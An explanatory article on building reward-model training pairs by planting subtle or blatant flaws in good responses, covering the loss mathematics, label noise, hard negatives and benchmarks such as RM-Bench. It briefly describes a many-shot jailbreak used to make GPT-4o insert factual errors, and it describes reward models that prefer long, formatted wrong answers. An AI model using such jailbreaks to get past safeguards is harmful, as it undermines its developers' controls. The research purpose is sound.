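# Subtle and blatant degraded responses as training negatives for reward models

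## How a reward model learns from a response made worse on purpose

A reward model is trained to score responses to a prompt, with higher scores for better responses. Developers build reward models because the qualities they want from an assistant are hard to write down as a formula, while people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores. A simpler use is to sample several responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, if the reward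 model fails to detect a kind of error, its scores do nothing to prevent that error.

### From a pair of responses to a loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled better (chosen) and one labeled worse (rejected). The labels don't indicate how good either response is in absolute terms.

To turn such labels into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Give every item a hidden strength, a positive number. A judge then picks item i over item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score, which lets the score be any number, positive or negative. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one,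 and r(x, y) the score of a response y. The probability that the chosen response wins is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y⁺) leaves 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where

Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

is the score gap. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the probability is simply σ(Δ). Training adjusts the model's weights to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimizing, on average over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss:

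loss = −log σ(Δ)

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so it is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally (Δ = 0). It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other and rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The model therefore has to learn from the difference between the two responses. The standard design is a language model with a small added layer that produces a single number at the last token. Each response also gets one label as a whole, which does not mark the sentence that contains the flaw.

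### Why developers plant flaws

Developers can get bad responses by sampling several from any policy and having someone rank them, and many do. But two responses written independently differ in dozens of ways, and the label doesn't show which difference made one worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair whose prompt asks for one survey question about customer experience. The chosen response is one question. The rejected response opens with "Sure!", gives a numbered form of fourteen items and ends with thanks. It is worse because it ignores the instruction, but a model could fit the pair equally well by giving lower scores to numbered lists or politeness. Properties that correlate with quality in the training data without causing it are called spurious features. More often, length and heavy formatting correlate with the preferred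 response, and reward models learn to overrate them. If the rejected response is instead a copy of the chosen one with a flaw edited in, length and layout can stay nearly the same, so the flaw is most of the difference the model can learn from.

Sampling also produces some kinds of mistakes more often than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) compares wrong answers from ordinary sampling with wrong answers from a model trained to make them plausible. The ordinary ones contain mostly logical errors, which the paper rates as easy to detect. The plausible ones contain mostly errors of knowledge, such as a wrong theorem in an otherwise coherent chain of reasoning. (The paper trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, but the kinds of mistakes sampling produces don't depend on how the samples are used later.) *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which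 studies the task of finding statements on which two narratives agree or conflict, uses natural mistakes where possible. It takes rejected responses from a weak model, discards those that are correct, empty or very different in size from the right answer, and fills the gaps with minimally corrupted copies of the right answer.

Whoever plants a flaw in a response knows which copy has it, an advantage that a judge comparing two natural responses lacks. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) tested three commercial language models as judges on 337 human-labeled pairs of natural tutor replies. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. They also had a language model worsen or improve a reply in one named respect, and took the label from the direction of the edit. Two annotators who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 97%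 and 92% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the edited pairs, because the annotators were checking a proposed ranking and their sample included some crude contrasts.

### The recipe

The details vary from project to project, but the basic procedure has five steps.

1. Take a good response. Srivastava and colleagues start from responses already marked as chosen in a preference dataset. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) starts from answers by OpenAI's o3 model and assumes that they are valid. Neither starting point is certain to be good; "chosen" only means better than the alternative.
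2. Name a quality. Srivastava and colleagues prompt a language model for five mutually exclusive attributes that matter for the question at hand, and then for five concrete elements that raise or lower each attribute. Petukhova and Kochmar drew up their list from discussions among human annotators; it includes pointing out the student's mistake and guiding the student step by step.
3. Have a language model rewrite the response so that this quality gets worse and everything else stays as it was.
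4. Check the result. A second prompt can show a language model both versions and demand a verdict of pass or fail. People can also check a sample by hand, as happened with 96 corrupted answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.
5. Label the pair, with the original as chosen and the degraded response as rejected.

Step 3 never works perfectly. Srivastava and colleagues call their edits approximations because changing one attribute can also change others. For example, making an answer less clear may change its length, which brings a spurious feature back into the pair.

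The recipe also does not specify how bad the copy should be, and developers have given their language models opposite instructions. Srivastava and colleagues' checking prompt accepts a degraded response only if the chosen quality is "noticeably weakened, not subtly reduced". In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) needed flawed steps by AI agents to test whether a model's internal signals still reveal errors after an earlier step has gone wrong. Their prompt asks for a subtle and plausible error in the same tone, format and length. Petukhova and Kochmar had 52,540 pairs in which one reply was factually wrong or generally poor. They called such comparisons trivial and kept a random 854 so that these would not dominate the data.

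### Severity and detectability

In these instructions, "subtle" can refer to a flaw's severity or its detectability. Severity is how much worse the flaw makes the response for the person who relies on it, and detectability is how easily a reader or a model can find it. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together, but a cooking example shows how they can differ.

Suppose somebody asks how hot the middle of a chicken breast should be before it comes out of the oven, and the good response is "at least 74 °C". The US government's *Safe Minimum Internal Temperature Chart for Cooking* lists this temperature, as 165 °F, for all poultry. According to *Information on Validation of Labeled Cooking Instructions*, from the US Department of Agriculture's food-safety agency (FSIS), it achieves at least a 7-log reduction of *Salmonella*, so at most one bacterium in ten million survives. Here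 are four ways to edit the response.

| Edit | Severity | Detectability | Is the edited copy worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at least 64 °C" | grave | hard to notice | yes |
| "serve it raw" | grave | obvious | yes |
| "chiken" for "chicken" | trivial | obvious | barely |
| "at least 75 °C" | none | hard to notice | no |

Changing one digit of the official cooking temperature, so that the response says "64 °C", is a near-miss error because the response still looks almost the same as the good one. A cook who trusts the altered figure gives up the margin of safety that the official one provides and could make a family ill, so the error is as serious for the cook as many obvious ones. "Serve it raw" is a blatant error, which a reader would notice at a glance.

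The altered number in the last row doesn't make the response worse. Like "64 °C", "75 °C" is a plausible number that replaces the right one, but 74 °C is a minimum, and a chicken at 75 °C meets it. A procedure that asks for one altered number and labels the altered copy as worse has therefore produced a mislabeled pair, in which the rejected response is as good as the chosen one. The correct label also depends on the prompt. If the user had asked for the exact official figure, "75 °C" would be a small error.

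How easily a flaw is found also depends on the reviewer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) compared how often human contractors and two language models found bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code. The contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on a task, caught far fewer of the bugs than either model did, and some lacked the domain knowledge the code required. So a developer who finds the flaws in a batch of degraded responses hard to spot has learned more about human readers than about the reward model.

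### Hard for which model?

For a reward model, the useful concept is the hard negative, a rejected response that the current model scores close to the chosen one, or above it. Whether a response is a hard negative depends on the model as well as the response. For example, "At least 64 °C" is a hard negative for a model that knows little about cooking temperatures, but an easy one once the model has learned the correct figure.

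The score gap between a good answer and a degraded one also changes during training. The layer that produces the score is new when training begins, so its early scores have little to do with quality, and even "serve it raw" may score close to the good answer. After a few thousand pairs, the model may score the good answer 4 points above "serve it raw", for a loss of 0.02, but only a fraction of a point above "64 °C". With more training, "64 °C" may become easy to tell apart too.

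Developers who want hard negatives therefore have to use a model to find them. Srivastava and colleagues first train a baseline reward model on the original preference data and run every edited pair through it. They keep a pair only if the baseline gives the wrong side a probability above 0.2, which corresponds to a score gap Δ below about 1.4. They measure hardness only once, using the baseline rather than the model they go on to train. In the related field of training search systems, *RePair* (2026) builds pairs that are hard for a particular system by starting from that system's own failures. It takes an item that the system wrongly retrieved and edits only the detail that made it wrong, so that the edited item fits the query and the original becomes its near-identical counterexample.

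This kind of filter can keep pairs that have nothing to teach, because it cannot distinguish them from pairs the model has yet to learn. In the chicken example, a sensible baseline model scores "74 °C" and "75 °C" about equally, so it gives the degraded response a probability near 0.5 and the pair stays in. The checking step then has to catch the mistake. That requires knowing that 74 °C is a minimum, which is the sort of knowledge near-miss pairs are meant to teach.

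### What a pair can teach and how far to trust its label

Developers thus have to trade label accuracy against how much the reward model learns from each pair. The label on a blatant pair is nearly always right, but once the model scores an answer like "serve it raw" several points below the good one, the loss is close to zero and similar pairs add little. Near-miss pairs can still correct the model's errors, but they are also the most likely to be mislabeled, and a wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

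Petukhova and Kochmar found that annotators agreed less on tutor replies that were closer in quality. They scored the replies with a weighted sum of quality ratings, on a scale that ran up to 4.55, and had four annotators compare the same 86 pairs. The annotators agreed perfectly with each other on the 22 pairs whose scores were more than half a point apart. On the 64 closer pairs, agreement fell to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even on the widely separated pairs, the annotators sided with the ranking formula only 88% of the time. Nobody had planted flaws in these replies, so the numbers do not transfer directly to degraded responses, and 22 pairs is a small sample. But checking a response made only slightly worse on purpose takes the same kind of fine judgment.

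A developer can accept some "75 °C" pairs if the reward model learns enough from the "64 °C" pairs. How many are too many depends on how much the model learns from each correct near-miss pair and how often an edit meant to make the response worse fails to do so. Both vary with the kind of flaw.

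## What the mathematics of the training loss predicts

The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss quantifies both sides of this trade-off. By this calculation, near-miss pairs are much more useful for training than blatant ones, as long as most of the near-miss labels are correct. But the calculation simplifies how training works, and under more realistic assumptions the advantage is smaller.

### The push that one pair exerts

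Training lowers the loss, −log σ(Δ), in small steps. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of one pair's loss is

d loss / dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ)

The slope is negative, so lowering the loss means raising the score gap. The strength of a pair's effect on that gap is σ(−Δ), which equals the probability that the model gives to the rejected response being the better one. The strength is 0.5 for a pair with equal scores and 0.95 for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 3 points. Once "serve it raw" scores 4 points below the good answer, the strength is down to 0.018. It never reaches zero, but it takes a thousand pairs at Δ = 4 to match the combined strength of forty pairs at Δ = 0.2.

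Now suppose some labels are wrong. Take a group of pairs that the model cannot tell apart, say answers with one altered number, and let ε be the share of them with the wrong label. Let Δ stand for the score of the truly better response minus the score of the worse one. A correct label pushes Δ up with strength σ(−Δ). A wrong label presents the pair the other way round and pushes Δ down with strength σ(Δ). Because σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1, the expected push is

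(1 − ε) σ(−Δ) − ε σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ) − ε

This is zero when σ(−Δ) = ε, so learning settles at

Δ = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

At that point the model's probability for the better response matches the share of correct labels. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores can reproduce how often each response wins in the data, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss recovers those frequencies.

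The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody measured them.

| Pair | Δ now | ε | σ(−Δ) | Expected push | Δ settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant, already learned | 4 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 4.6 |
| Near-miss, fairly good labels | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.450 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| Near-miss, poor labels | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.450 | about 0 | 0.2 |

With 15% of its labels wrong, the near-miss pair still has an expected gradient almost forty times as large as the blatant pair's. It remains larger until about 44% of the near-miss labels are wrong.

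An average over many pairs hides how much the effects of individual pairs on training vary. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies random label flips in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper corrects the loss for a known flip rate ε and bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound grows with 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To keep it constant, a developer needs about twice as many pairs at ε = 0.15 as with perfect labels, six times as many at 0.30 and a hundred times as many at 0.45. The bound covers a simple class of policies and may overstate the shortfall for others, but it plausibly places the sharp drop in performance at a flip rate well below 44%.

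The settling point has an odd consequence for severity. The gap that the model ends up with depends on how reliable the labels are, and the harm that the flaw could do doesn't enter the formula. If edits of the "64 °C" kind carry 15% wrong labels, the model learns a gap of 1.7 for them, against 4.6 for "serve it raw", although both errors are grave. (Margin terms, which write a required gap into the loss, are one attempted repair.)

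When a judge labels the pairs, ε tends to rise as the two responses become more similar. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that larger reward gaps make preferences more reliable, and that labels may become noisy when the two responses are too similar. Planting flaws weakens this link because the label comes from the edit. ε then depends on whether the edit did what the developer intended, so two nearly identical answers can have a label that is almost certainly right.

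### From the score gap to the model's weights

The push acts on the score gap, but training can only change weights. By the chain rule, the change in the weights is the push multiplied by the sensitivity of the score gap to those weights, and this sensitivity is small when the two responses look alike inside the model. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work this out for the standard design, writing h for the list of numbers that the language model passes to the added linear layer. For that layer, the size of one pair's update is exactly

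σ(−Δ) × ‖h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)‖

where the second factor is the distance between the two lists. For the rest of the network the same product is an upper limit, up to a constant, provided the network is smooth enough.

The model may represent "64 °C" almost identically to "74 °C", but "serve it raw" very differently. If the distance between representations is ten times as large for the blatant pair, the near-miss pair's advantage shrinks from a factor of almost forty to less than four. At the start of training, when every score gap is near zero and the loss pushes equally hard on all pairs, the blatant pair would move the weights ten times as much as the near-miss pair.

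Xie and colleagues checked the effect on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled preference pairs. Among pairs with nearly the same Δ, updates grew with distance, and the reasoning pairs, which often match a correct solution with one containing a single mistake, had both the smallest distances and the smallest updates. They then divided each pair's loss by its distance, measured relative to a running average. Across two small base models and two training datasets, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7. This is decent evidence that small distances weaken updates and that the weaker updates reduce accuracy. However, accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat pairs barely changed, so weak updates don't explain every hard comparison.

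A similar product appears in Fisher information, which measures how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) shows that, for a linear score layer, each pair contributes the square of its difference in features times p(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ) is the predicted chance that the chosen response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at Δ = 0.2 and 0.018 at Δ = 4. A blatant pair at Δ = 4 therefore contributes as much information as a near-miss pair at Δ = 0.2 if its features differ about 3.7 times as much. Shen and colleagues compare an overly easy pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They conclude that developers should choose pairs for annotation with varied features and moderate differences in reward.

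### A model with three features

The amount of information in a pair is only part of the matter, because a blatant pair may be informative about the wrong thing. Consider a reward model that sees just three features of a response, namely correctness, length and fluency:

r = a × correctness + b × length + c × fluency

All three weights start at zero. In the blatant pair, the good response is better by 1 unit of correctness, longer by 3 units and more fluent by 1 unit, so the gap in score is Δ = a + 3b + c. Many settings of the weights fit this pair equally well. For example, the gap is 4 when a = 4 and the other weights are zero, but it is also 4 when b = 4/3 and the other weights are zero, in which case the model scores responses by length alone.

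Gradient descent finds a solution in between. Each step raises the weights in proportion to the feature differences, so the weights grow in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1. When Δ reaches 4, a is 0.36, b is 1.09 and c is 0.36, and length accounts for most of the gap. By then the push has fallen to 0.018 and learning has nearly stopped.

A near-miss pair that differs by 1 unit of correctness and nothing else has Δ = a. Since b and c don't affect its loss, training has to raise a until it is near 4. Here is how a model scores some new comparisons after training on only one kind of pair until the gap reaches 4.

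| New comparison | Δ after blatant pairs only | Δ after near-miss pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, longer and more fluent against wrong, shorter and clumsier | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correct against wrong, otherwise equal | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Correct against wrong but 3 units longer | −2.9 | 4.0 |
| Fluent against clumsy, otherwise equal | 0.4 | 0 |

The model trained on blatant pairs prefers a wrong answer to a correct one if the wrong answer is long enough, even though its training loss was almost perfect. The last row shows that a model trained only on near-miss pairs about correctness learns nothing about fluency. Near-miss training also doesn't remove a preference for length that the model has already learned. If it follows training on the blatant pairs, a rises to 4 but b stays at 1.09, so a wrong answer that is 4 units longer still scores higher than a correct one. Lowering b requires pairs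 in which the better answer is shorter. Srivastava and colleagues prove a more general result about recovering the attributes that cause quality, also in a simplified setting.

Neural networks show the same behavior without hand-picked features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for it. In one experiment there, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures whose light intensity indicated the correct label, and was then tested on unmodified pictures. Whiskers and body shape were visible throughout training, but the network had not learned to use them. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network used both axes of its data to separate two classes. When a few training points were shifted slightly so that one axis was sufficient, the network ignored the other. In each case the easy feature drives the loss toward zero,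 leaving too little gradient to learn anything else. Blatant pairs are prone to this because so many features separate the two responses.

### Hard negatives in contrastive learning

Researchers in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart, faced the question of how hard a negative example should be years before reward models became common. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) trained a face-recognition network on triplets made up of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. The loss is zero once the stranger's photograph is farther away than the matching one by a margin of 0.2 in squared distance. Most possible triplets already meet this condition and contribute nothing to training, so *FaceNet* searched for triplets that still violated it.

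They also advised against using the hardest negatives. A search across the whole training set would turn up mostly mislabeled and badly photographed faces, and early in training the hardest negatives could make the network collapse and map every face to the same point. Their compromise was the "semi-hard" negative, which is farther away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin. For a reward model, the counterpart is a rejected response that already scores below the chosen one, but only slightly.

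The worry about mislabeled examples applies directly to reward models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of 1,000 edited pairs have wrong labels, and a filter for hard pairs keeps 20% of the correctly labeled ones and 90% of the mislabeled ones. It keeps 190 good pairs and 45 bad ones, so ε rises from 5% to 19%. The worry about collapse applies less clearly. If a reward model gives every response the same score, each pair still pushes it away from that state with strength 0.5, as long as the model represents the two responses differently at all.

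Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, have the most useful evidence on whether the damage comes from hardness itself or from the false negatives that come with it. They trained image networks without class labels and used a parameter, β, to favor negatives that the network currently placed near each example. Moderate hardness helped. On the image dataset STL10, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points over the standard method, and the network needed 60 passes through the data to match what the standard method reached in 400. Raising β further did not keep helping. But when they used class labels to form the matching pairs, which let their method correct properly for false negatives, accuracy kept rising with β until it leveled off.

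That suggests false negatives are the cause. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2022) follows the same logic and uses labels to restrict the search to negatives from other classes. In the formula above, a harder negative raises σ(−Δ), and careless selection also raises ε. The warning against the hardest negatives is much weaker for a developer who can verify that each planted flaw makes the response worse. A developer who can't should probably stay with something like semi-hard pairs. These findings may not fully apply to chatbot answers, because they come from work on images and the contrastive loss compares each example with many negatives at once.

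### Wide gaps in best-of-N data

More recent theory seems to recommend the opposite. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses to a prompt, labels the best one as chosen, and labels either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. A larger N widens the contrast between the two. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that this makes the reward easier to learn, because a trained model's scores always contain some error, and the error reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the true difference between the two responses. They call that difference the margin, but "target gap" is a safer name here because the difference is a property of the reward that the data define, while FaceNet's margin is a number in the loss.

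They derive how the target gap grows when the developer draws the rejected response independently of the chosen one. Let F(y) be the share of ordinary samples that are no better than response y. The target gap between a better response y and a worse one y′ is then

N × ln(F(y) / F(y′)) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

Each unit of N adds about 0.41 to the gap between responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, but only 0.06 to the gap between those at the 90th and 85th. The gap therefore grows slowly for close pairs, and it grows faster if more of the sampled responses fall between the two in quality.

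A large N reduces connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. As N grows, more of the data compare the very best response with the rest, or with the very worst, and comparisons between middling responses disappear. The same researchers' first paper also found this problem in a simulation with 16 possible responses. Extremely easy and extremely hard rejected responses both gave low connectivity, accompanied by poor accuracy.

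Which effect is stronger depends on the amount of data. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulation, large N was better with few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upward N = 2 did at least as well. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts and responses from a Llama model, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. Small N caught up with large N there as the data grew but never did better, so the evidence against wide contrasts is weaker outside the simulation.

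For reasoning tasks, the paper recommends sampling from a model good enough to produce many nearly correct solutions, because those cover the range between a plausible mistake and a right answer. The authors' test on grade-school math problems supports this only loosely. As predicted, accuracy fell when they favored high-scoring responses, but it rose when they removed some medium-scoring ones. They attribute the rise to the sampled responses already being strong.

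This conflicts with the case for near-misses less than it first appears to. The push σ(−Δ) measures how much a pair can still move the model, while the target gap measures how much error the finished ranking can withstand. A planted near-miss can have a wide target gap, because the settling formula gives pairs with 1% wrong labels a target of 4.6 however similar the two texts look. Best-of-N sampling widens the gap by choosing responses far apart in quality, but reliable labels on small edits could also widen it without changing the text much. None of these papers tests the second method, and the small distances that Xie and colleagues describe would slow it down.

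### Where the assumptions fail

The formula σ(−Δ) − ε assumes that wrong labels occur at random among similar pairs, but errors in planted flaws are more systematic. Suppose 15% of the altered-number pairs are of the harmless "75 °C" kind. If the model can't distinguish these pairs from the rest, the errors average out and it learns a modest gap with the right ranking. A more capable model can distinguish them. The correct gap for these pairs is zero, but every label pushes it up, so the model learns to give a lower score to any departure from the official figure. More data of the same sort reinforces the mistake. The correction by Chowdhury and colleagues doesn't help here because it assumes one flip rate for all pairs.

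The rewritten copy is always the rejected one, so any habit of the rewriting model, such as a favorite phrase, predicts the label perfectly. In the three-feature example, this habit would be a fourth feature that differs in every pair. The near-miss pair would then lose its main advantage, because the reward model could fit it without learning about correctness. Including some pairs in which the rewrite improves the response, as Petukhova and Kochmar do, makes such habits less predictive of the label.

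Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula fits exactly when the developer draws the chosen and rejected responses independently for each prompt. Making one response by editing the other strongly violates this condition, and they warn that the formula may then be the wrong model for the data. Also, if every label agrees with a consistent ranking, a flexible enough model can always lower the loss by widening the score gaps, so the size of the final gaps depends on when training stops and on what limits the model.

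If no set of scores can reproduce the preferences, the mix of pairs affects what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward then depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison. Even with unlimited data, a model trained mostly on blatant pairs could rank some responses differently from one trained mostly on near-misses.

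## Which errors reward models miss, according to diagnostic benchmarks

The case for near-miss pairs depends on reward models scoring near-miss answers about as high as correct ones. Diagnostic benchmarks test this by running trained reward models on labeled preference pairs. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

An early test with graded negatives measured a language model's choices instead of a reward model's scores. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 pick the right answer from a list and varied how wrong the other candidates were. Easy negatives were far from the topic, and hard negatives were subtly wrong. On XSUM, a summarization task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time against easy negatives but only 19% of the time against hard ones. Human accuracy was about the same at both levels.

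GPT-4 is well behind current models, and its result is also hard to interpret. Guessing among five candidates would score 20%, so unless the lists were longer, GPT-4 chose wrong summaries more often than it would have by guessing. It may have missed small errors, or the wrong summaries may have had some attractive quality, such as length, that outweighed their errors.

### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

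*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) can separate these two explanations. It covers chat, code, math and safety, and its wrong responses come from different sources.

The chat errors are planted. The researchers took 519 prompts about factual matters, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them, and then had it add a factual error to each answer. For this they used a many-shot jailbreak, a prompt that opens with many examples of unwanted behavior so that the model continues the pattern. Here the examples were 23 corrupted sentences, one of which gives the human knee a "middle cruciate ligament" that doesn't exist. Human annotators dropped a prompt if the original answer contained a mistake or the corrupted one didn't. Only 183 prompts survived, about a third. (The paper also gives the number as 129, but its published accuracies fit 183.)

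The code and math errors are GPT-4o's own mistakes, not planted ones. The benchmark collects several GPT-4o answers to each problem, checks them with unit tests or against the known solution, and keeps one correct and one incorrect answer. This yields 228 code items and 529 math items. One code problem asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The rejected function uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14, so it fails only on some numbers that end in .5.

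The two responses in each safety pair differ blatantly. For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as one asking how to kill an enemy in a video game, the chosen response helps and the rejected one refuses. For 284 harmful prompts, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one, from a model without safeguards, gives harmful information.

Each response then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's answers are usually long and use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o strips the formatting to make a detailed plain version and summarizes that to make a concise one. Three versions of the chosen response against three of the rejected one give nine comparisons:

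| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average over the three cells with that name. The names refer only to style. All nine cells contain the same mistake, so a comparison is "hard" when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, whether the mistake is subtle or blatant.

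An example from the paper shows both problems. A correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong copy replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong copy 4.47. A wrong version with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

### Small differences and misleading styles

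A rough model splits the typical score gap between the right and the wrong answer into a content part, c, and a style part, s. The gap is c + s in easy comparisons, c in normal ones and c − s in hard ones. If individual gaps follow a logistic distribution around these values, the log-odds of normal accuracy estimates c, and half the difference between the log-odds of easy and hard accuracy estimates s. The last two columns of the table below show these estimates. The accuracies of the first three models are from 2024.

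| Model and domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, chat | 92.7 | 72.3 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, math | 75.5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, chat | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
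| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, math | 44.5 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (2026), chat | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (2026), math | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (2026), code | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The Skywork model had the best average accuracy (70.1%) of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024. Across all domains, its accuracy was 89.0% at the easy level, 74.7% at the normal level and 46.6% at the hard level. Liu and colleagues highlight the hard score because it is below chance, but a below-chance score is a sign of style bias. A model that missed small errors but had no style bias would score near 50% at all three levels.

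Style bias and insensitivity to content don't always occur together. The InternLM2 model was almost unaffected by style in math but strongly biased by it in chat. SOLAR, a chat model that scores answers by its own token probabilities, slightly favored plain answers. That preference gave it 60% accuracy on hard math comparisons, which is misleading on its own because the model's normal accuracy shows that it could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones.

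The 2026 scores come from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a public preference dataset, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its averages over five training runs (87.6% easy, 70.6% normal and 42.4% hard) are close to the best of 2024 but don't represent the best of 2026. According to the paper, the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias is the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs.

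When style is matched, the Gemma model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of error. It ranked refusals of harmful instructions higher in 98.6% of comparisons, and helpful answers above needless refusals in 92.2%. It ranked the correct answer higher in 73.2% of comparisons with planted factual errors, 60.6% with wrong math solutions and 52.2% with faulty code, the last barely better than guessing. This order is consistent with reward models detecting blatant errors and missing subtle ones, but the domains also differ in how much knowledge they require. Style is also matched imperfectly in chat, where the detailed rejected answers average about 16% more tokens than the chosen ones. In math the average lengths are almost identical, so length probably doesn't explain the low accuracy there.

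The same paper has the best evidence that the two failures have separate causes. Its method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects the model's losses on RM-Bench, then reweights the pairs to shift those losses. One version was meant to make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones. In chat, easy accuracy fell to 65.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, so the preference for elaborate answers almost disappeared. Yet normal accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, and the model still missed about a quarter of the planted errors. In code, each of these accuracies changed by less than a point.

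Liu and colleagues had found something similar in Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores distinguished chosen from rejected responses only in the safety domain. In math and code, the scores of the two groups largely overlapped, so scoring correctness separately didn't help much there.

### Near-misses in the work of AI agents

Mistakes are harder to find in a long record of actions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which tests judgments of whole agent trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of user messages, calls to outside tools, tool outputs and replies as an AI agent works on a task. The benchmark's 1,171 pairs cover complex planning, recovery from tool errors, requests the available tools can't serve, and requests the agent should refuse.

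Its near-misses start from trajectories that a panel of language models scored highly. OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a small edit to the text the user sees and leaves the recorded tool calls and outputs unchanged. Each edit introduces one failure, such as recommending a weaker alternative or following a constraint the user has since changed, and keeps the style close to the original.

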